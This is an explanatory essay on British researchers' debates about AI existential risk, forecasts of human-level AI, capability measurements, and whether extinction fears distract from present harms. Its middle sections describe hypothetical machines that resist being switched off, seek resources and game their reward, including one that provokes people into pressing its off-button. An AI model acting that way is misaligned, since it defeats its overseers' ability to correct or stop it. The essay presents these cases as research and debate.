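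Those restraints would have to go into what AI researchers call a reward function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. The machine then chooses the action with the highest expected score. IBTimes UK reported that Shanahan used the Sorcerer's Apprentice as an example of how this goes wrong. In the Disney version, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him and cannot make it stop. The broom floods the house without any malice, simply by continuing to do its job.

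An engineer might try to prevent this by adding moral constraints. Any action that broke one would get an overwhelmingly negative score, so the machine would never choose it. Shanahan wrote that this sounds like a good idea but is "surprisingly difficult to implement".

For example, suppose a delivery robot gets 100 points for each parcel and loses a million points if it injures someone. If every trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury, the expected penalty is 1,000 points, ten times the reward, so the robot never leaves the depot. If the engineers cut the penalty to 50,000 points, the expected penalty falls to 50, so the robot delivers its parcels and injures someone on about one trip in a thousand. Whatever the penalty, the robot avoids only what the formula counts as an injury. If the engineers listed broken bones but forgot about poison, the robot has no reason to avoid poisoning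 people.

A delivery company can correct such mistakes as it finds them, but Shanahan worried about a machine so powerful that people might get no chance to correct even the first one.

### Making it human-like instead

In a talk at Cambridge in February 2015, Shanahan said that if nothing could stop people from developing human-level AI, they had two options. They could build a ruthless optimiser with no moral reasoning, or base the machine on human psychology and perhaps on the human brain. "Right now my vote is for option two," he said. Such a machine would need to recognise others, communicate, form relationships and feel empathy.

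He feared that people would choose the first option anyway. Companies would want ruthless maximisers because these make money, and governments would build military ones in case their rivals did. Even so, he told his audience that banning any AI research would be premature, since there was no evidence yet that anyone would reach human-level AI.

Shanahan himself acknowledged a drawback. In the abstract of the talk, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Minds Like Ours* (2015), he asked whether people really want to make something that can suffer. Someone who copied a mind, ran it without rest and deleted it afterwards might be doing something terrible to it.

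A machine modelled closely on people might not be safe either, because it might share their worst tribal instincts. Tony Prescott had dismissed the idea of a hostile AI because he thought it assumed that machines would have those instincts. Empathy restrains most people most of the time, but it has not prevented wars, and no human has ever thought thousands of times faster than everyone else.

In his own book, Shanahan imagined engineers adjusting a brain-inspired AI until it wanted only to work, and wrote that many corporations would see this "willing intellectual slave" as the perfect employee. This suggests another difficulty, because if companies will adjust a copied brain for profit, the second option gradually turns into the first.

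### How sure was he?

Shanahan was much more confident about some steps than about others.

| Claim | How confident he was |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible | Very: the obstacles are technological, not conceptual |
| It will exist by 2100 | "Increasingly likely but still not certain" |
| It will lead to superintelligence | "Almost inevitably" |
| Superintelligent machines will turn against people | A slim chance, in Perkowitz's summary, but too serious to ignore |

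Shanahan and Winfield both thought a disaster unlikely, but for different reasons. Winfield was most doubtful that a superintelligent machine would be built, and if he was right, people would be safe for a long time whatever they did. Shanahan was more doubtful that such machines would cause a disaster. He thought their behaviour would depend on how people designed them and what rewards they set, so the outcome could depend on research done before the machines were built.

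### Bostrom's case for expecting the worst

Nick Bostrom was much less sure than Shanahan that the last step would go well. He told Ingham and Mollard that machines would eventually surpass people and that there would be "significant existential risks associated with that transition". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his comparison of humanity in *Superintelligence* to "small children playing with a bomb". He also gave a reason why the machines would take what people need to live, which Hawking had left out on the BBC and Winfield had left unexplained in his fourth "if".

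Burden (2023) retells Bostrom's best-known example in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Telling it to stop at one million might not prevent a similar disaster, because the machine can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. It keeps counting, and might turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

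Bostrom used what he called the orthogonality thesis to answer the common objection that a really intelligent machine would know better than to do this. The thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a very intelligent machine could still have a stupid goal.

Bostrom also argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already listed several, including staying in existence and acquiring resources. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told AFP in December 2014 that evolution had hard-wired the motivation to survive into people, and that it would be very difficult to give it to a machine. On Bostrom's argument, nobody would have to, because a machine designed to make paperclips would try to stay switched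 on so that it could keep making them.

Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues that shows why it is hard to make a machine willing to be switched off. If being switched off scores lower than carrying on, the machine resists. If it scores higher, the machine misbehaves until somebody presses the button. Setting the two equal doesn't work either. Suppose a safe plan and being switched off both score 10, and a reckless plan has a 10 per cent chance of scoring 50 and otherwise scores nothing. The reckless plan alone is worth only 5 points on average. But if the machine can provoke people into pressing the button whenever the plan fails, it gets 10 points instead of nothing, and the average rises to 14, which is more than the safe plan scores.

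All of this assumes a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Burden objects that people don't obviously work that way, so human-level intelligence does not require it. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who wanted to build such machines, also criticised this picture of intelligence in a response to Bostrom's book. The objection also applies to Shanahan's ruthless optimiser.

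It weakens Bostrom's conclusion more than Shanahan's. Bostrom's conclusion depends on a machine that never has enough, and the orthogonality thesis shows at most that someone could build one, not that anyone is likely to. Shanahan said only that people might build one and had strong commercial reasons to try. A machine that pursues a bad goal with moderate determination could still do great harm.

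Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, was alarmed by the machines but scorned predictions of when they would arrive, which had been failing since 1956. In his book *Smarter Than Us*, he argued that people run the world because they are the cleverest things in it, and that anything cleverer would take their place.

### Rees, Price and Wolpert at Cambridge

The Cambridge researchers held a wider range of views. Huw Price based his case for concern mainly on how bad the outcome would be. His co-founder at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the cosmologist Martin Rees, was rude about the singularity. In his book *Our Final Century* he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and he compared their belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture.

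But Rees did expect robots with superhuman intellect within a few centuries. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, he worried that computer networks might come to behave like a single brain with goals "contrary to human welfare". He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants" that could out-calculate people but not outwit them. He was in effect advising people not to build a general intelligence, which is a stricter policy than anything Shanahan proposed. Shanahan would have allowed people to build one carefully, and he hoped for brilliant artificial scientists, which Rees's policy would have meant giving up.

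The neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert, who studies how the brain controls movement, answered the same questions. He said no robot could match the dexterity of a five-year-old, and he thought it highly ambitious to expect a machine with anything like human creativity within 50 years. He still called it "reasonable to be concerned" that robots might one day be more intelligent than people and design better robots than themselves. The feature is probably older than Hawking's warnings, because the university described Rees's centre as an "early stage initiative".

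Wolpert was more relaxed about the near future. He said that the real intelligence in a computer virus is its malicious designer, and that the benefits of computers outweigh the damage. He thought the same would probably be true of robots. His views show how little "concern" commits anyone to, since he accepted that Hawking's self-improving machine was possible and still thought people would be better off with robots in the meantime.

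The third expert in the feature, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, thought that fear of robots reflects people's fear of each other more than anything about machines. She pointed out that no robot had ever risen up, though none had yet been capable of it. She may well be right about why stories of robot uprisings are popular, but people can fear a real danger for bad reasons.

### The open letter of January 2015

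The open letter that Stuart Russell had drafted brought many of these people together. It came out of the conference in Puerto Rico, and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published it on 11 January 2015. The letter started with just over 70 signatories and had nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute's page now shows 11,251.

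The letter's signatories said that AI had mostly been a search for techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and they asked for more research on making systems robust and beneficial. They attached a list of possible projects in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that Louise Dennis used on robots in Liverpool. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

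The prominent signatories on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include a good many people who worked in Britain:

- **Cambridge:** Hawking, Price, Rees and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller.
- **Oxford:** Bostrom, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord from the Future of Humanity Institute, and the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Michael Osborne.
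- **Imperial:** Shanahan and Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision.
- **Sussex:** the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.
- **DeepMind:** its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

Winfield, Sharkey and Mark Bishop are not on that list, though Christopher Bishop of Microsoft is. But the letter contains little that any of the three would have had to reject. CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, published an explanation that week which began with jobs, driverless cars that cause accidents, and autonomous weapons. It mentioned human-level AI only towards the end, as something "decades away, or possibly even centuries".

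Someone who feared superintelligence could read the call for systems that do what people want as a call to work on the control problem, while an engineer could take it to mean building robots that don't break down or hurt anyone. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent critic of fears about superintelligence, also signed.

That breadth made the letter a success but also limits what it proves. Signatories didn't have to say how likely a disaster was or how to divide money between superintelligence and care robots, the questions British researchers disagreed about. The letter's careful wording also didn't prevent another round of alarming headlines. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* presented the letter as an attempt "to combat the dangers of the technology" and reminded readers that Hawking had warned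 of the end of humanity.

In September 2025 the institute asked for much more, in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. This is close to the kind of ban that Shanahan called premature in 2015, when he could still say there was no evidence that anyone would get as far as superintelligence.

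### Shanahan at DeepMind

By May 2018 Shanahan was a senior research scientist at DeepMind and a professor at Imperial, where he led the college's part in a new research centre on the future of intelligence. Although DeepMind was trying to build human-level AI, Shanahan (2018) said in *The Space of Possible Minds*, another piece for Edge, that he didn't think anybody was about to create it.

Shanahan had come to this view partly by watching a DeepMind program learn to play *Space Invaders* in his laboratory. For hours it was "utterly useless". It eventually became very good, but he thought it had no real understanding of the game. A person sees objects that move according to rules, and can use that knowledge in other situations. Shanahan wanted to combine neural networks with the older, logic-based AI in which he had trained, so that machines could also reuse what they learned.

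The program was also a small example of the first option in his Cambridge talk. It maximised a score and had nothing human about it, and it was harmless because it could act only within a video game.

The chatbots that followed fit neither of his options very well. Their makers trained them on enormous amounts of human writing, so they talk like people, but nobody modelled them on a human brain. In a 2023 *Nature* article, *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. On their view, if it begs a user not to switch it off, it is producing what a character in that situation would say, and the user shouldn't conclude that it wants to live.

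They did not find this reassuring. A chatbot that can send emails or use a bank account may do damage while playing a part, and someone it cheats out of money will not care whether it meant to. Shanahan had argued in 2015 that a machine could be dangerous without feeling anything, and by 2023 he and his co-authors thought it could also be dangerous without really wanting anything.

He has also kept working on whether machines could be conscious. Bi (2025) introduced an interview with him that May by saying that the answer matters for how people build and align AI systems as well as how they treat them. Shanahan had predicted in his 2015 essay that people would be unable to say whether an AI was suffering until they had an actual one in front of them. By then, he wrote, it might be too late to reconsider building it.

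## When did they expect human-level AI, and how have those expectations fared?

Murray Shanahan thought research done before human-level AI arrived could decide how well it turned out, so it mattered how long researchers had. In TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*, he put the chances of getting there within 30 years at "better than fifty-fifty". He was speaking after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the 30 years would end in about the mid-2040s. He had also said in 2014 that he did not expect human-level AI within the next 10 to 20 years.

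Most of the other British researchers expected a longer wait, though few gave a year. Alan Winfield gave one in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), which he wrote for Robohub after Ray Kurzweil gave that date in The Observer. Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, spoke to Ingham and Mollard of AFP in December 2014. Boden (2015), in *Human-level AI*, a public lecture at Cambridge, was the most doubtful.

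| Who | What they said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Winfield, March 2014 | Robots "will not be smarter than humans within 15 years" | After 2029 |
| Winfield, August 2014 | The gap may be wider than the one between present space flight and faster-than-light travel | None |
| Cohn, December 2014 | "not in my lifetime certainly", and "still many decades" | Many decades after 2014 |
| Nick Bostrom, December 2014 | "machine intelligence will eventually surpass biological intelligence" | None |
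| Tony Prescott, January 2015 | "a long time" before tests show machines matching people | None |
| Margaret Boden, June 2015 | General AI "isn't on the horizon" | None, and possibly never |
| Shanahan, after DeepMind's sale | "better than fifty-fifty" within 30 years | By about the mid-2040s |
| Nigel Shadbolt | "as far away as ever" | None |

Winfield's March prediction was about robots, Prescott's was about two particular tests, and Cohn's was about "full AI". A single new machine could therefore disprove some of these predictions but not others.

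### Why they expected a long wait

Winfield argued in March 2014 that human intelligence depends on having a body. Engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, and nobody knew how. Even if somebody had already built a robot with the right potential, he wrote, it would need years of learning, like a child, and might not finish by 2029. Robots also could not yet apply what they had learned to a completely different problem.

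He didn't expect faster computers to solve any of this. He compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is not much use without a design.

Cohn was more concerned about common sense. He told Ingham and Mollard that robots did badly in open, messy places full of noise, movement, objects and faces, because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people use to make sense of such places. Boden named a similar obstacle, which she called relevance. A person carrying a cup of tea across a room knows without thinking that how full the cup is matters and the colour of the walls doesn't. A machine may store thousands of facts about the room and still have no good way to pick out the few that matter.

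Winfield (2019) returned to the lack of a theory of intelligence. He compared looking for human-level AI without one to trying to build particle accelerators without the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the basic particles. The comparison undercuts his point, because physicists built accelerators in the 1930s and put the Standard Model together decades later, partly from accelerator results.

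Prescott based his "long time" estimate on machines' poor results in tests. In the Turing test, a machine has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Prescott noted on the World Economic Forum's website that nobody had ever won the $25,000 Loebner Prize for passing it. The University of Reading had recently claimed that a chatbot could converse as well as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English. Prescott was not impressed, since it is much easier to imitate a child using a foreign language than an educated adult using his own.

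His other test was Lovelace 2.0, devised by Mark Riedl at Georgia Tech. A judge sets arbitrary conditions for a creative work, and the machine has to meet them all. Riedl's example was a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. Prescott liked the idea of testing creativity but thought this test mostly measured problem-solving.

### Armstrong's study of past predictions

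In 2014 there was good reason to distrust promises that human-level AI would come soon, because people had been making them since the 1950s. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts in 2016 and reported that early researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these in chess and apply them elsewhere. Many also expected to work out how people think within years.

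Stuart Armstrong of Oxford tried to measure how bad such predictions were. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The resulting dates were often fifty years apart.

Experts most often predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. Researchers who pick such a date can claim to be working on something important, yet nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did not hold up, as only 12 of 55 predictions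 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They gave two reasons why knowing a lot about AI might not help anyone predict when human-level AI would arrive. First, people become good at forecasting when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. Second, it is much easier to predict how long hard work will take than when new ideas will come, so any date for human-level AI was a guess if it needed ideas that nobody had yet had. A manager can estimate how long it will take to finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since the nineteenth century.

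One of the study's best-known findings was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that they had misread their spreadsheet. They thought one column showed who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Both men accepted the correction.

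Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* published the result. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 per cent more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27 and 23 per cent. The difference may arise because people who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it. A reporter's choice of experts can therefore largely determine the answer.

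Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these looked much like the rest. This counts against the other predictions less than it seems to, because only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. The part of the study that holds up is its case for being very unsure about dates, which applies to pessimists as well as enthusiasts. Winfield was right to doubt Kurzweil, but neither Winfield nor Cohn had good grounds for words like "confident" and "certainly".

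### What general-purpose AI could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of progress since then is the time horizon, devised by METR, an American research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at more than five hours, roughly ninety times as long.

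These figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. In March it corrected its method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. Errors of that size are small compared with a ninetyfold rise.

A more serious problem is that the tasks have become too short to measure the best systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by spring 2026. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can replace someone for two working days, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length. If a project needed four such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the mistakes, it would succeed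 about one time in sixteen.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of about 126, and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model of that name 167. The index has no mark for human level, so it shows that systems are improving but not how far they are from that level.

This progress undermines several of Winfield's reasons. Language models have no bodies and learned largely from text, but they can write programs, translate and solve hard mathematical problems. Each copy of a model starts with everything the original learned, so it needs no childhood. There is still no accepted theory of general intelligence, but AI companies have made substantial progress without one, largely by using more data and computing power. They also needed good designs, as Winfield's cathedral comparison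 suggested, but data and computing power contributed much more than he expected.

Cohn's doubts about common sense have held up better. *SpatialText* (March 2026), a test of how well language models understand written descriptions of places, found that they were excellent at recalling where things were but failed badly when they had to work out how a scene would look to someone standing in it. For example, if a woman facing north has a window on her left, the window will be on her right after she turns round. On such problems, the models tended to fall back on arrangements that are common in text. Companies have released stronger models since, so some of these failures may no longer occur.

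In 2023, Cohn evaluated ChatGPT-4's spatial reasoning on a set of basic relations between regions, such as touching, overlapping and lying inside. *QSTRBench* (2026), a newer test in his field, cites that evaluation. If a cup is inside a cupboard that is nowhere near the window, a person sees at once that the cup isn't touching the window. People rarely write such things down, which makes them harder to learn from text.

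### Robots in messy places

The American roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts long before they had the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Much the same is true in 2026. A program can do hours of a skilled programmer's work, but nobody sells a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house and do whatever a cleaner could.

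The best counterexample to Cohn is the driverless taxi, which carries passengers through streets full of noise and movement in several American cities. But it is still narrow AI, because it does one job, mostly on roads its makers have mapped in detail.

Roboticists are also still working on the problems that Winfield listed. In November 2026 Robohub had podcast episodes about robots that learn like children and about making robots reliable where safety is critical. It also reported a method that lets swarms of robots learn by trial and error in simulation and then keep working in the real world. These are only a few items from one website, but there would be little need for this research if robots could already cope with any new place.

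### Forecasters still disagree

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, expected it in 2047. In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was much earlier, with the first general AI system expected in October 2032.

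Part of the gap comes from the institute's very demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, well-informed people's forecasts differ by nearly two decades, and the later dates are close to what Shanahan expected in 2014.

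### Which predictions have failed?

Shadbolt's "as far away as ever" does not describe where AI stands today, whatever he thought was still missing. Boden's claim that general AI isn't on the horizon has also proved wrong, though she may yet be right that nobody will ever achieve it. Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel has held up poorly too, because AI has improved enormously in twelve years while physicists have got no nearer to such travel.

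Prescott was wrong about Lovelace 2.0, at least as he described it. Chatbots could write a story about aliens and a talking cat within about eight years of his article, which is hardly "a long time" for a technology that researchers had pursued since the 1950s. But he had already said that not everyone would consider meeting such conditions creative, so he doesn't have to accept that the chatbots are.

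Winfield's prediction for 2029 has not been proved wrong, with three years left. It was about robots, so it could still prove correct even if a program with no body became better than people at every desk job. His reasoning would then be wrong, though, because he thought that human-level intelligence needed a body.

It is too early to judge Cohn, but if the Metaculus forecast is right, his "many decades" will be less than two. Shanahan's estimate will be hard to judge even in the 2040s, because he gave only slightly better than even odds, and neither outcome would clearly prove that wrong. No number of years without such a machine could disprove Bostrom's "eventually".

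Being wrong about the date does not make any of these researchers wrong about the danger, because the date concerns only the first of Winfield's five "ifs", whether a human-equivalent machine is built. Even if one is built in 2032, he could still be right to doubt the other four.

Dates matter more for deciding when to start work on safety. Suppose that making such a machine safe takes 25 years of research. Someone who expects the machine in 60 years can put off the research for 35. If the machine arrives after 20 years instead, the research will not have begun, and even if it had started at once, it would still have been five years from completion. Starting early for a machine that never comes wastes some researchers' time, which is a much smaller loss.

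In the same lecture, Boden said there was "already plenty to worry about", even if such a machine was never built. Her list included unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots.

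## Did worry about the far future draw attention away from present harms?

Margaret Boden thought there was plenty to worry about without a superintelligent machine. Alan Winfield had gone further in 2014, when he wrote in the text he sent to The Observer that people who worried unnecessarily about the singularity were "taking our eyes off other risks that we should really be worrying about". His two examples, man-made climate change and bioterrorism, are not harms done by AI.

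At the end of the article, he made the separate point that people should worry about "present day AI rather than future superintelligent AI". Later critics usually treated the two points as one. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Three different things might be lost to such a distraction:

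- **Public attention.** People who hear about extinction might care less about bias, lost jobs or climate change.
- **Research money.** Funders might pay for work on superintelligence instead of work on existing systems.
- **Political time.** Ministers and officials might spend their meetings on the wrong danger.

A minister could spend a week on extinction while voters went on worrying about their jobs, so evidence about one group's attention doesn't settle the question for others. And if people talk a lot about extinction and neglect something else, they might have neglected it anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this objection to critics who say that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT created the interest and investment, which made more people worry about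 extinction.

### Lawrence and the AI that nobody noticed

Neil Lawrence, then professor of machine learning at Sheffield, answered Musk and Hawking by name in March 2015. In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (Lawrence, 2015), he wrote that most of his colleagues thought sentient, self-replicating AI was beyond the horizon of current research. He worried less about machines than about "the humans with enhanced powers of data access".

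Lawrence said companies were accumulating data as the Bank of St George had accumulated capital in medieval Genoa. The bank became so rich on its clients' money that it financed the emperor Charles V and governed many of the city's possessions. A supermarket loyalty card or a text message reveals little by itself, but a company that links many such records can learn about someone's personality, health and planned purchases. Lawrence feared a "data-oligarchy", in which a few people would use this knowledge to affect a great many.

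Christopher Columbus, one of the bank's clients, owned the money in his account and could take it out. Lawrence complained that people had no such right over their data. He wanted the law to give them more control, and he wanted them to be able to find out which facts about them led to an algorithm's recommendation. He had a stake in giving people more control, as he advised a start-up that aimed to let users reclaim their data. He also raised a problem that ownership would not solve, which is that parents who share their own genetic information also share some of their children's.

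In his second article, for The Guardian that June, he wrote that successful AI was "emerging slowly, almost without people noticing". It already ranked posts on Facebook, placed Google's adverts and chose Amazon's recommendations. He called this "creeping AI" and thought it became creepy when a computer second-guessed people who didn't know where it got its knowledge.

Lawrence shared Winfield's priorities but explained the neglect differently. On his account, people overlook creeping AI because it works well and stays in the background, so they would probably have overlooked it even if Hawking had never spoken. Lawmakers did notice the problem with data, and since 2018 European law has included a qualified right to have personal data erased. Hawking's warnings didn't prevent this, but that is only weak evidence about their effect, because the European Commission had proposed the right in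 2012, before he made them.

### Public attention

The best test of whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms is by two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*, reports three online experiments from February, May and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants in total.

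Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. In Studies 1 and 3, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In Studies 2 and 3, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

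The extinction headlines did have an effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
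| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the rise of 0.18 clearly remained significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The one fall, in Study 2, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. But Study 2 was the only study with British participants, so the British evidence is less reassuring than the American evidence.

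The bigger weakness is that the ratings didn't make participants choose between risks. A participant could give both extinction and bias ten out of ten, but has limited time to read about them. Participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas Winfield was complaining about a story that newspapers kept returning to. And the ratings were all about AI, so they don't show whether worry about AI drew attention away from climate change. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than in the title of her paper, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

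Extinction has also been a minor topic in recent newspaper coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 per cent covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 33 per cent covered legal harms and harms to people's rights. Existential risks appeared in 7 per cent of all the articles and 9 per cent of those from Europe.

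The language model GPT-4o sorted the articles, and it put about 15 per cent of a hand-checked sample into a plainly wrong category. The true share for existential risk could therefore be noticeably higher or lower, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The count also gives a front-page story about the end of humanity the same weight as a short item on an inside page. It starts in 2022, so it doesn't cover what readers saw in the months after Hawking's interview.

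Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the story that worried Winfield frightens people but does not hold their attention for long.

### Research money

After Hawking repeated his warning in Cambridge in October 2016, a sceptic wrote in The Conversation that announcing an "existential threat" brought researchers "generous funding" and a chance to mix with the technology elite. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI.

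Such a gift takes money from other research only if the donor would otherwise have funded that research. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics. In that case the gift takes money from research on bioterrorism, one of Winfield's own examples, but not from research on biased algorithms. A public research council with a fixed budget, by contrast, has to take every pound it spends on superintelligence from something else.

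Work on present harms still attracted funding when public concern about extinction was at its height. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI projects, mostly concerned with present harms. The total does not show whether they would have given more had the public been less worried about extinction.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem to form two largely separate groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. This makes it less likely that one field has grown mainly by taking people from the other. But the two groups can still apply to the same funders.

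### Political time

Winfield's argument is strongest for governments, because a summit has a limited number of sessions. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and a parallel G7 process had given priority to speculative catastrophes. They said this had left a "visibility gap" around discrimination, privacy violations, exploited workers and environmental damage.

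They supported this with a review of research on the harms of AI, which they sorted into 14 types. The review shows that researchers were publishing a great deal about present harms, so the gap was between what researchers studied and what governments discussed, though the review doesn't measure how governments divided their time. The summit's programme gives the complaint some support, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and only one with effects on society.

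This does not directly contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who tested individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two and concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not settle the effect on funding and regulation. Some British politicians have accepted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

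The agendas did compete in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was among those who criticised the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

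The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replied in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge (Kyle, 2025). That may be true, but an official testing whether a model will help someone make nerve gas can't spend the same time testing whether it treats job applicants fairly.

However, attention shifted from bias mainly to crime and national security, not to superintelligence. Fraud and images of child abuse are present harms, and biological weapons were on Winfield's list of neglected risks. Kyle mentioned possible danger from "the models themselves" only near the end of his letter.

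### The Cambridge replies

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". The Cambridge researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) rejected this division in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, where they argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of problems as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up now could affect what happens much later. For instance, a law that makes companies report accidents with today's AI would still be in place when the systems were more powerful. People working on present problems could also use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

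*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If recommendation algorithms left people unable to agree on basic facts, for example, a country might respond badly to a deadly pandemic.

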